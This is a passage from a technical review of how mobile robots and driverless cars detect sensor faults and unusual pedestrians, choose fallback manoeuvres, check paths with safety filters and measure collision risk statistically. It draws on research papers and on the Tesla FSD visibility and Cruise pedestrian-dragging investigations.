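A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. Many systems merge the sensors' data into one result, and Possenti and colleagues warn that this can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor.

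*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate monitors on a driverless car. The first compares the object lists from several different networks and excludes any network whose list differs too much from the rest. The second looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to simpler software that groups laser points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians.

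This arrangement responds differently to faulty outputs and unfamiliar objects, but the alarms don't always match the causes. An unfamiliar animal can make the networks disagree even when every sensor works, and networks that all use the same faulty laser may agree. The simpler software also needs laser data, so it can't make up for a failed laser.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) uses physics to check a network's estimate of a vehicle's position, size and heading. It calculates the radar points such a vehicle should produce and compares them with the measured points using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. A large distance means the estimate fits the radar data poorly.

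The robot can also use its own movement to find the fault. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts what the robot's perception software should output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control commands to make the faults easier to tell apart. Checking whether sensor sweeps stay identical while the wheels turn is a simple case of this.

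### Learned monitors and corrupted sensors

Some faults have no simple signature, so engineers also train networks to recognise degraded data. The camera monitor in *VALISENS* (2025) checks for bad weather, permanent image defects, and dirt, ice or fogging on the lens. As the camera's condition worsened, an object detector's accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.54, then to 0.28. A monitor could signal that the lens needs cleaning or reduce the robot's reliance on the camera before the score fell that far.

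Such monitors need examples of faults. Possenti and colleagues released software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded data, at four levels of severity, and labels every affected frame. They note that existing data sets mostly cover bad weather and include few hardware or software faults.

Other work trains the detector itself to cope. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested car detectors that merge camera and laser data into a map seen from above. They then added Grace-BEV, which has a camera path that works without the laser and a small network, called a router, that adjusts how much the detector relies on that path. The table gives the mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one of the three detectors they tested:

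| Condition | Standard detector | With Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Laser reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| Laser covers only the front 120° | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| Laser lost | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| All cameras lost | 56.2 | 63.6 |

When the laser failed, the standard detector found nothing, although its cameras still worked. Grace-BEV then did about as well as a detector that used only cameras, which scored 32.6. Some larger networks designed for sensor loss scored higher, up to 41.0.

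The detector had to be trained on sensor failures to handle them well. Zhang and colleagues removed the laser data from a quarter of the training samples and the camera data from another quarter. When they kept the laser data in every sample in these stages, the score without a laser was 5.2. Even with the full training, the detector did poorly when both sensors failed together. In the heaviest simulated snow, which corrupted both, it scored 2.5, compared with 0.5 for the standard detector.

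The router is also poor at detecting faults. Its average reliance on the laser-guided path fell from 0.81 to 0.49 when the laser failed, but the values for clean and corrupted data overlapped considerably. It produces one value for the whole scene, so it can't show which sector is blind.

*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports the same weakness in standard detectors when either sensor's data are missing, corrupted or noisy. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trained its detector only on clean data, then tested it with fewer laser beams, a narrower laser field of view and fewer cameras. Its detector scored best under every type of sensor corruption, so a suitable design can help even with faults absent from the training data. All these tests measure how well a car detects objects, not how many collisions a robot would avoid.

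### Tesla crashes in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to remove radar from the system in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Fortune (2024).

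By March 2026 the regulator had identified nine such incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) finds that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before the crash. In some further crashes, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine.

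A second kind of sensor is meant to solve this problem. A camera blinded by glare may miss a pedestrian and give no clear sign that it has missed anyone. Radar could have provided an independent check, though the record doesn't show that it would have prevented these crashes.

The investigation remained open in July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise each kind of poor visibility, and which kinds it can't recognise. It also requests material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The investigation now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

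### Uncertainty in the robot's own actions

The checks described so far examine the sensor data or the detector. Flögel and colleagues instead measured how uncertain a policy was about its next action and tried to separate model uncertainty from noise.

Flögel and colleagues' policy gives an average and a variance for both the robot's speed and its change of heading. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually learns a single variance for all situations, but they let the variance depend on what the robot observes. This made training unstable, so they capped the variance and added a penalty that pushes it towards zero as training goes on.

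To measure uncertainty, the robot runs the network 20 times with dropout. If run k gives the average μₖ and the variance σₖ², the two measures are

model uncertainty = (1/20) × Σ (μₖ − mean of all μₖ)²

noise = (1/20) × Σ σₖ².

For example, if four runs give average turns of −20, −10, 10 and 20 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, model uncertainty is 250 square degrees and noise is 25. The average turns differ in direction between runs, but the spread within each run is fairly small. If all four runs gave an average turn of 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 16, model uncertainty would be zero and noise would be 256.

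The ensemble version uses the same formulas with 20 separately trained networks. Both versions also measure how much the network's internal features vary, but do not divide that variation into two kinds.

Dropout also improved the policy itself. When Flögel and colleagues trained and tested the new policy with random start and goal positions, it reached the goal in 99.4% of episodes when trained with dropout and 59.5% when trained without it.

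### Switching to ORCA

When the robot is uncertain and close to someone, it hands control to ORCA and treats each person's radius as 1.5 times its measured size. Like Lütjens and colleagues, its designers chose not to rely on lower speed.

The switch happens only when either the model uncertainty about heading or the variation in the features exceeds a threshold, the nearest person is within a distance limit that depends on relative speed, and the robot is not already moving away. The printed formula adds half the relative speed to the distance, which would delay the switch for faster people, so it probably contains a misprint. The thresholds for dropout are 0.03 for heading and 0.3 for the features, and those for the ensemble are 0.08 and 0.0033.

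Flögel and colleagues set these values by hand after studying how uncertainty changed under each disturbance. They had also trained a network to predict collisions from the uncertainty, but it worked well only for action noise, meaning random errors in how the robot carries out its commands.

For these tests, they trained the policies with just one simulated person, who swapped places with the robot. They then added noise to the observations or actions, made people move up to eight times faster, or added more people. The switch prevented the following shares of the collisions that happened without it:

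| Disturbance | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 100% | 79% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |
| Action noise | 6% | 0% |

Dropout did better in every test. The near-total failure under action noise makes sense if the robot also carries out ORCA's commands inaccurately.

The other results are encouraging but may not carry over to a real robot. Flögel and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same kinds of disturbance used in the tests. They also don't say whether ORCA received the noisy positions or the true ones. A real robot has no true positions, so ORCA would have to steer with the same faulty data as the learned policy.

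The simulated people also followed a version of ORCA and shared the work of avoiding the robot. In the earlier example of a robot meeting someone looking at a phone, the enlarged radius raises the required sideways distance from 50 to 65 centimetres, so the robot's half of the swerve grows from 25 to 32.5 centimetres. That is still 17.5 centimetres less than the 50 needed to pass safely.

### Why the two uncertainties rise together

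If the two measures identified the cause, noisy observations would mainly raise the noise measure, and unfamiliar people would mainly raise model uncertainty. The table shows how much each measure of heading uncertainty grew with dropout per unit of disturbance, relative to its normal level. The units differ between rows, so only the ratios are comparable.

| Disturbance | Growth in model uncertainty | Growth in noise measure | Ratio |
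|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 2.00 | 0.57 | 3.5 |
| Action noise | 0.67 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| Faster people | 0.25 | 0.04 | About 6 |
| More people | 1.99 | 0.90 | 2.2 |

Model uncertainty grew faster in every row. The ratios for both kinds of noise fall between the ratios for faster people and more people, so no single cut-off ratio separates faulty data from unfamiliar behaviour.

Flögel and colleagues consider dropout better than the ensemble at separating the two kinds, because the ensemble's model uncertainty was always high. But the ensemble's ratios for heading are in the expected order, at about 0.6 for both kinds of noise and 1.7 for more people, while the order is reversed for speed commands. Neither method can therefore diagnose a fault dependably.

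The simple training explains much of this. The policy was trained with only one person and clean observations, so crowds and sensor noise are both unfamiliar to it, and either can raise model uncertainty. The noise measure is also an output of the network, and Flögel and colleagues point out that it is reliable only where model uncertainty is low. Training with sensor noise and varied crowds might better separate faulty readings from unfamiliar behaviour, but they did not test this.

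Research on other networks suggests the problem would not disappear entirely. *Position* also argues that errors built into a model inflate the noise measure. Another 2025 paper, also shortened to *Position*, is about language-model agents and cites an ensemble of image classifiers whose two measures were almost perfectly correlated.

In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found a mathematical reason for part of this in classifiers. An ensemble with a limited number of networks cannot produce some combinations of the two measures. When the ensemble is highly confident, the noise measure must be larger than model uncertainty, whatever the true cause of the doubt. Larger ensembles reduce this limitation.

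A robot can still use a rise in either measure as a reason for caution, but it needs the direct checks to choose a response.

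## Choosing an avoidance manoeuvre and checking it before it is carried out

Once a robot detects something unusual, it can take a detour, pass at a greater distance, slow down, stop, or hand control to a more cautious policy. Each option prevents some collisions but can cause others.

| Response | Safer when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | There is free space and time to reach it | Someone else is in that space |
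| Wider berth | The alarm is uncertain and the path is broad | The path is narrow or has a kerb |
| Slowing | The robot can't tell where the danger is | Someone follows closely, or the robot is crossing a road |
| Stopping | Nobody is heading for the place where it stops | A runner is approaching, or the robot blocks the way |
| Cautious policy | The substitute's assumptions hold | People don't behave as the substitute expects |

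### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping removes only the robot's own speed, so a person moving towards it can still run into it. For example, a delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second detects a jogger 8 metres away, running straight towards it at 3 metres per second. The robot takes half a second to respond, which reduces the gap to 6 metres. If it then brakes, the jogger reaches it 1.9 seconds later unless the jogger swerves. If it instead turns and drives sideways at its normal speed, it is almost 2 metres out of the way when the jogger passes, ignoring the time it needs to turn.

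A detour doesn't work against a dog running at 9 metres per second. After the same half-second, the dog is only 3 metres away and covers that distance in a third of a second. The robot could move 33 centimetres sideways in that time, less than half its 70-centimetre width. Braking is probably better, because a dog can more easily run round a stationary robot.

Swerving can also endanger somebody else. If a dog is on the robot's left and a person is on its right, the variance-weighted cost function of Lütjens and colleagues can assign a higher cost to uncertainty about the dog than to a certain collision with the person. The robot should therefore rule out any swerve that would hit a known person before it compares the remaining options by cost.

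Slowing down suits a robot that has lost part of its view. At half its normal speed, a delivery robot needs about 0.33 metres to stop, instead of the 0.8 metres calculated earlier. But it also takes twice as long to get anywhere, including off a road crossing.

Sudden braking can itself cause injuries. Cruise, an American driverless-taxi company, warns in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that unexpected braking may lead a road user following closely to hit the car from behind. NHTSA examined 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise's cars and found that the cars had contributed to 10 reported crashes, four of which involved a vulnerable road user and caused injury. NHTSA selected the braking events by measures such as deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate, so the figures don't show how often braking made things worse. None of the cases it examined in which a Cruise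 car had become stuck led to a crash or an injury.

Pedestrians can trip over a robot that stops among them. *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds* argues that such a fall may do more harm than the collision the robot stopped to avoid.

Where the robot stops also matters. A robot 0.7 metres wide that stops in the middle of a 1.5-metre-wide pavement leaves 0.4 metres on each side, which is too little for a person 0.5 metres wide to pass. If it stops against one edge, it leaves 0.8 metres on the other side, which is enough.

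A substitute policy has its own assumptions about people. ORCA, which Flögel and colleagues used as their substitute, assumes that others will do part of the swerving needed to avoid a collision. It can also stop a robot in a dense crowd, where there may be no velocity that meets its safety criteria.

### When every path looks unsafe

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call this standstill the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

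A short calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the robot must keep its centre at least 1.1 metres from the centre of every person. Each person then closes off a circle with an area of 3.8 square metres. If people stand at random, the chance that a given spot is free is

e^(−people per square metre × 3.8).

The chance that a given spot is free falls from 68% with one person per 10 square metres to about 2% with one person per square metre, and the robot needs an unbroken line of free spots.

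Suppose 0.4 metres of that distance is an allowance for forecast errors. With perfect forecasts, the robot could reduce the distance to 0.7 metres, but a given spot in the denser crowd would still have only a 21% chance of being free. Better forecasts therefore help but do not solve the problem. Trautman and Krause go further, arguing that neither the forecasts for individual people nor their uncertainty contributes much to freezing.

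*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that overcautious forecasts can together rule out every movement, but that even a robot that knew everybody's future path could freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. People in a crowd walk towards gaps that have not opened yet, because others move to make room. A planner that treats people's paths as fixed can't use those gaps. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) notes that a feasible path typically exists even when the robot has frozen.

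In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues built a model that forecasts how a robot and the people around it will cooperate to avoid each other. They completed 488 robot runs in dense crowds to study whether this cooperation improves navigation.

Relying on cooperation is risky around unusual pedestrians. A robot that drives towards a gap it expects someone to open can hit a person who is looking at a phone and doesn't move aside. Scoring each person's cooperation separately, as in *AVOCADO*, is a compromise that lets the robot count on room only from people who have already begun to make it.

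Another approach is to avoid places where the robot might get stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) uses forecasts of pedestrians' paths to mark a zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, then steers the robot round it. It limits how far the robot turns, because a sharp turn could swing the sensors away from people nearby. In challenging scenarios, freezing fell by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. A robot that is already stuck can ask people to make room. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system that did this with speech, movement and touch.

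### Training a policy not to freeze

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a policy that rarely freezes, even in crowds denser than it was trained on. Their simulated arena, 3 by 3 metres, held 11 to 16 people during training and up to 21 (2.3 per square metre) in the tests.

The policy receives a fixed number of slots for the nearest people, ordered by distance, and a few numbers that summarise the rest of the crowd. Unused slots always hold the same value. Zhang and colleagues also capped the number of slots that people could fill, so that a larger crowd would not fill slots that had been constant throughout training. Without this cap, the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision fell from 86.4% to 2.0% with 21 people, but did not change with 15 or fewer.

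They also changed the reward. The simulator gives each situation a score, called a potential:

potential = −(weight × distance to goal) − η × (penalties for being close to people).

At each step, the policy receives a reward equal to the new potential, slightly discounted, minus the old one. Moving towards the goal therefore increases the reward, while moving too close to people reduces it well before any collision. The factor η shrinks as more people come near, because otherwise the penalties in a dense crowd could outweigh the reward for progress.

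The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without hitting anyone. ORCA had an advantage in this comparison because it received everyone's exact position and velocity.

| People in the arena | New policy | Same policy without η | ORCA | SARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 96.2% | 97.8% | 95.2% | 47.0% |
| 15 | 94.8% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 34.0% |
| 21 | 86.4% | 80.4% | 74.8% | 9.8% |

The new policy largely solved the freezing problem, standing still less than 1% of the time and reaching its goal in more than 98% of episodes at every density. With 21 people, it must therefore still have hit someone on the way in roughly one episode out of eight.

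These tests changed only the number of people, who all followed a rule-based controller, so they don't show how the policy would act around someone who behaves strangely. The factor η could make the policy worse in that situation, because in a dense crowd it reduces the penalty for closeness to everyone, including the person who needs more room.

### Safety filters

A robot can also keep an efficient planner and check its proposed movements with a safety filter before carrying them out. The filter is a separate monitor that either accepts each movement or replaces it with a safer one.

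Filters differ in what they check and how they intervene. Model predictive shielding accepts an action only if a fallback could then bring the robot to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. A predictive safety filter looks for the smallest change that makes the proposed action safe.

Both usually rely on knowing a safe final state. For a robot arm behind a fence, that could be standing still. A robot in a crowd has no such state, because people can walk into it after it has stopped. Its filter can check only the next few seconds and must rely on forecasts that may be wrong.

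### How CoCoNav checks a path

Guo and colleagues designed CoCoNav for these conditions. The planner first proposes a path over 12 future steps. It penalises paths that come close to a person's prediction region, whose size follows recent forecast errors, but it doesn't forbid any path. Strict prohibitions can leave a planner with no solution, which is the freezing problem again.

The monitor then applies a strict test to the proposed path. At every step, and for every tracked person, it requires

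distance between centres ≥ robot's radius + person's radius + safety margin + radius of the prediction region.

Designers can add a small reserve, which is zero in the example below. The monitor rejects the whole path if it fails for any person at any step.

The robot then tests a library of simpler manoeuvres in the same way, including holding, slowing, braking in a straight line and braking while turning. From those that pass, it picks the one with the best combination of spare distance, speed and smoothness.

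If no manoeuvre passes the test, the robot brakes within its normal acceleration limit. It tests the braking manoeuvre too. If that test fails, the robot still brakes and records that it had no confirmed safe action. It executes only the first command of any manoeuvre before planning again. On a four-legged robot, the planner ran 50 times a second.

The record of unconfirmed actions is useful because it also covers braking, which can fail the test like any other manoeuvre if a runner is about to reach the robot. The robot still brakes, since the library contains nothing better, but its engineers can later find the moments when no manoeuvre passed the test.

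### Passing someone in a corridor

As an illustration, take a robot with a radius of 0.35 metres and a person with a radius of 0.25 metres. With a safety margin of 0.1 metres and a prediction region of 0.4 metres, their centres must stay

0.35 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.1 metres apart.

The robot and the person meet in a corridor 2 metres wide, where the person's centre is 0.5 metres from the left wall. If the robot touches the right wall, its centre is 1.65 metres from the left wall. The two centres are then 1.15 metres apart, which is enough for the robot to pass with 5 centimetres to spare.

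If the person's recent movements have been harder to forecast and the region has grown to 0.5 metres, the required distance is 1.2 metres and the pass fails the check. In CoCoNav, a person behaving oddly elsewhere could have the same effect, because it uses the same radius for everyone.

Braking doesn't necessarily prevent a collision. If the robot stops in the middle of the corridor and the person keeps walking, their centres will be only 0.5 metres apart when they draw level, less than the 0.6 metres needed to avoid a collision. The robot should move to the right wall before it stops, but even there the person will pass at 1.15 metres, which is below the test's minimum distance. Once the forecast extends to the moment they draw level, no position beside the person in the corridor meets that minimum.

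Waiting by the wall can still help, because the region for the moment of passing tends to shrink as that moment approaches. Forecasts for half a second ahead are usually more accurate than those for two seconds ahead. The test accepts the pass once the region has shrunk to 0.45 metres or less. If the region doesn't shrink in time, the robot could back away to a wider place, but only if engineers have put reversing in its library.

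### How often the robot may come too close

Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often the robot breaks its safety margin. The share of time steps in which it comes too close to someone is at most the sum of:

- the chosen miss rate for the prediction regions
- a remainder that shrinks over time
- the share of steps in which the tracker has missed a relevant person
- the share of steps in which the robot had no confirmed safe action.

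If the miss rate is 10%, the tracker misses somebody in 3% of steps, and the robot has no confirmed action in 4% of steps, the limit is the sum of these rates, 17%, plus the remainder.

The remainder shrinks very slowly. After a large number of steps T, it is approximately

(π × C / 2) / ln T + 3 / T,

where C is a constant that controls how strongly the regions react to accumulated misses. With C = 1, the remainder is 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and still 11 after a million. A smaller C reduces it, but also changes how the regions behave.

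The robot can count its unconfirmed actions as it drives, but to count the people it has missed, someone would have to compare its tracks with an independent recording. The calibration also ignores sensor noise by treating the tracked positions as correct, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A faulty laser could therefore lead the monitor to approve a path around a position where nobody is standing.

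### What the check costs

To measure the effect of the check, Guo and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in a simulated crowd of eight people. One imposed penalties so high that they worked almost like prohibitions. The other two used soft penalties, one with the check and one without it.

| Version | Time to goal | Path length | Mean closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-hard constraints | 46.82 s | 19.03 m | 0.65 m |
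| Soft penalties only | 26.75 s | 13.35 m | 0.52 m |
| Soft penalties and check | 28.83 s | 13.90 m | 0.56 m |

The check added 8% to the travel time, while near-hard constraints added 75%. The 4-centimetre gain in distance is less certain, because it could be due to chance if this test, like the paper's main comparison, used ten trials per setting.

Guo and colleagues don't specify whether they measured these distances between centres or between bodies. If they measured between centres, 0.56 metres is less than the sum of the two radii, 0.6 metres, so the circles representing the robot and the nearest person would overlap in an average episode.

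The checked planner also had a collision rate of 20% in another test with eight people, where its reported average time and distance were the same. Guo and colleagues don't say how many of these collisions came from missed people, unconfirmed actions or forecast errors, so it is unclear which part of the system an engineer should improve.

The main comparison is stronger evidence for soft penalties. The adaptive method of Dixit and colleagues uses its prediction regions as constraints in the planner. When eight people walked towards the robot, those regions grew so large that the robot averaged 102 seconds and never reached its goal within the time limit. CoCoNav took 39 seconds and succeeded in nine trials out of ten, with no collisions. With every crowd of eight or twelve people in the comparison, CoCoNav succeeded in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%.

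### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Fallbacks can injure people when the software misjudges the situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had stopped in the road, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on its response to the crash, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

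According to Exponent, the taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the first contact. One-twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The software could respond to a collision in several ways, including an emergency stop and a move to the outermost lane. It selected the wrong response because it had the pedestrian's position wrong. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used by the collision software could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and selected pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software rejected that position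 as a stopping place because of an error in its map.

A better label would not have changed the fallback, because for this decision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The decision required her position, which the software no longer had.

Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. After 3.8 seconds, one wheel began to slip because her body resisted the car's movement. Two seconds later, the difference in wheel rotation triggered another fallback, which stopped the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

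The car was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the term means only a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly. If so, an effort to avoid blocking traffic contributed to a much worse injury.

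Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. He also argues that it should wait briefly for remote staff, who connected to this car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Exponent likewise concludes that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

A check like CoCoNav's would not have been enough here, because the car had no track of the woman, and a monitor that compares paths with tracked people would have detected no conflict. The missed-pedestrian term in the limit that Guo and colleagues prove covers this kind of failure. The rule suggested earlier for the cat under the Waymo taxi, to stay still until whoever is underneath has left, would also have helped.

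Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems and describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles, so the fault could easily have gone unnoticed in ordinary driving until someone was hurt. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed its investigation after Cruise had ceased operations.

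## Testing on behaviour that was absent from training

Pohland and colleagues point out that researchers usually test a learned policy on the same pedestrian model they trained it on. The starting positions and goals change between episodes, but the simulated people follow the same rule as in training, so a robot can pass thousands of tests without encountering unfamiliar behaviour. A more useful test includes people whose behaviour was absent from training.

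### Holding back whole kinds of behaviour

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recorded tracks, of which 50 show runners. If a random fifth is set aside for testing, about 40 runners stay in the training data, and the test only shows how the system handles more examples of behaviour it was trained on. To make running unfamiliar to the system, the engineer has to remove all 50 runners from the training data and keep them for the test. The engineer can then put the runners back, remove the people who zigzag, train again, and do the same for each remaining case.

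To test the whole robot, every learned part has to be trained without the behaviour used in the test. The policy on Pohland and colleagues' TurtleBot was trained without people standing still, but its detector was a standard network whose training photographs probably included many of them. The trial therefore tested only the policy on something unfamiliar. An equivalent test of the whole robot with a dog would need a detector, a predictor and a policy all trained without dogs.

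An engineer can also spoil a test by hand-tuning settings on the kinds of disturbance it contains, as Flögel and colleagues did with their alarm thresholds. It is safer to hold back at least one kind of behaviour until all the settings are final, and then to test on it only once. If the engineer adjusts the system after seeing the result, that behaviour no longer counts as unfamiliar.

### Testing the alarm and the response separately

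When a robot hits someone, the cause may be a missing alarm, a late alarm or a poor manoeuvre. The collision rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it helps to test detection and response separately before testing the whole robot.

An engineer can test detection without moving the robot, by running the software on recorded or simulated data and comparing its alarms with a list of the people who are actually atypical. To test the response, the engineer bypasses the detector and tells the robot which person is atypical. Three comparisons are useful: a robot that receives no alarm, a robot that receives a false alarm about an ordinary person, and a robot that is cautious around everyone. The tests by Katyal and colleagues lacked the last of these.

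As an illustration, suppose the robot hits an atypical pedestrian in 10% of runs when it receives a correct alarm and in 40% when it receives none. If the detector catches 95% of these pedestrians, the complete robot should have a collision rate of

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%.

If the measured rate is 20%, the alarms are probably arriving too late or pointing at the wrong person, so the engineer should check the timing and the tracking before redesigning the manoeuvre.

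### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed case | An atypical person or animal that raises no alarm while the robot can still respond |
| False-alarm rate | Share of ordinary people who raise an alarm |
| Warning time | Time from the alarm to the last moment at which the robot can begin a safe response |
| Collision rate | Share of runs with at least one collision |
| Intrusion time | Share of the time that the robot spends too close to people or in places they are about to occupy |
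| Timeout rate | Share of runs in which the robot doesn't reach its goal within the time limit |
| Worst-case average | Average of a measure over the worst 5% or 10% of runs |

Warning time depends on the pedestrian as well as the detector. A walker who first appears 8 metres away leaves a delivery robot 2.5 seconds to judge the situation, so an alarm after 1.8 seconds gives 0.7 seconds of warning. A sprinting child of six or seven leaves only 0.7 seconds, so the same alarm comes 1.1 seconds too late and counts as a missed case.

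The collision rate can be misleading without the timeout rate. In the crossing-flow test of Li and colleagues, a robot that followed the social force model collided in 16.8% of runs, compared with 21.4% for their own method. The social force robot had fewer collisions because it seldom made much progress. It ran out of time in 81.4% of runs and reached its goal in only 1.8%.

Papers also define "success" differently. Pohland and colleagues and Li and colleagues don't count a run as a success if the robot hits someone. Guo and colleagues count any run in which the robot reaches its goal in time, so one of their tests has a success rate of 100% and a collision rate of 20%.

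Averages over all runs can hide the worst ones. In Pohland and colleagues' tests with mixed crowds, a robot using the original SARL policy spent 17.0% of its time in people's personal space on average, but 47.6% in the worst 10% of runs and 55.2% in the worst 5%. The full method reduced these worst-case figures to 31.3% and 36.1%. But with 100 runs, the worst 5% is only five runs, so one unusual episode can change the result substantially.

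A worst-case average suits measures that vary by degree, such as intrusion time, but is of little use for collisions, which either happen or don't. If a robot collides in 11% of runs, every run in the worst 10% contains a collision, so the average would be the same at a collision rate of 50%.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose 1 pedestrian in 500 is atypical, and a detector catches 95% of atypical pedestrians but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, 20 are atypical and the detector catches 19. It also flags 499 of the 9,980 ordinary ones, which makes about 26 false alarms for each correct detection. To reduce that to one, the detector would have to flag only about 0.19% of ordinary pedestrians.

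These rates are per person, while many papers give rates per observation, which can look much better than they are. A robot observes an approaching walker about 13 times. If each observation had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 49% of ordinary walkers would trigger at least one. Real errors tend to repeat from one observation to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but could still be far above 5%.

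With so many false alarms, an emergency stop at every alarm is hard to justify. Suppose only one in 100 stops for an atypical pedestrian prevents an injury, because most such people would have passed safely anyway. Stopping at every alarm then prevents more injuries than it causes only if fewer than about one in 2,600 unnecessary stops injures someone. If each stop also adds five seconds, the 518 alarms add 43 minutes in total, while passing a little wider, at half a second each, would add just over four minutes.

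A graded response can increase with the evidence. An alarm from this detector is 19 times as likely for an atypical pedestrian as for an ordinary one (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the probability from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 27. That justifies giving the pedestrian extra room but not much more. A second, independent sign with the same error rates would raise the probability to 42%, which is a good reason to slow down, and a third would raise it to 93%.

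This works only if the signs are independent. Two networks trained on the same crowd probably make many of the same mistakes, while unexplained laser readings and a failed forecast are more likely to have separate causes. The robot also can't wait for three signs when a dog is running at it. If measured position and speed show that a collision is close, it should respond to that directly, however ordinary the pedestrian seems.

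### How many runs are enough

A test without collisions doesn't show that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
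|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For larger numbers of runs, 3 / n is a good approximation.

Guo and colleagues ran their planner ten times in each of nine simulated settings and recorded no collisions in seven of them. Each of those seven results is compatible with a true collision rate of one in four. Across all nine settings, there were two collisions in 90 runs, which is compatible with an average rate of up to 6.8%. Results from ten runs can also vary between tests. For eight people walking in random directions, the paper reports a collision rate of 10% in one table and 20% in another, which is a difference of one collision if both tests had ten runs.

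In 100 runs by Pohland and colleagues, their full method collided in 11, so its true collision rate is probably between 6% and 19%. The original policy collided in 26, which gives a range of 18% to 36%. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Li and colleagues ran 1,250 episodes per setting. That is too few to separate their method from its closest rival in a familiar crowd, where the collision rates were 2.24% (likely range about 1.5% to 3.2%) and 2.72% (about 1.9% to 3.8%). In the crossing flow, the rates were 21.4% and 26.8%, a gap too large for chance to explain. A researcher would need about 3,800 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 3%.

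Li and colleagues ran thousands of episodes with three unfamiliar crowds. This gives precise results for those three kinds of behaviour but very little information about any other kind, and more episodes with the same crowds would not help. The formula applies to kinds of behaviour as well as to runs, so a robot that copes with ten randomly chosen kinds of odd behaviour could still fail on 26% of all kinds. In practice, engineers choose the kinds they can think of rather than choosing at random, so the true share could be higher.

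Ordinary driving is a slow way to find rare failures, so engineers have to create dangerous situations on purpose. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco could recur as often as once every 10 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without such a collision.

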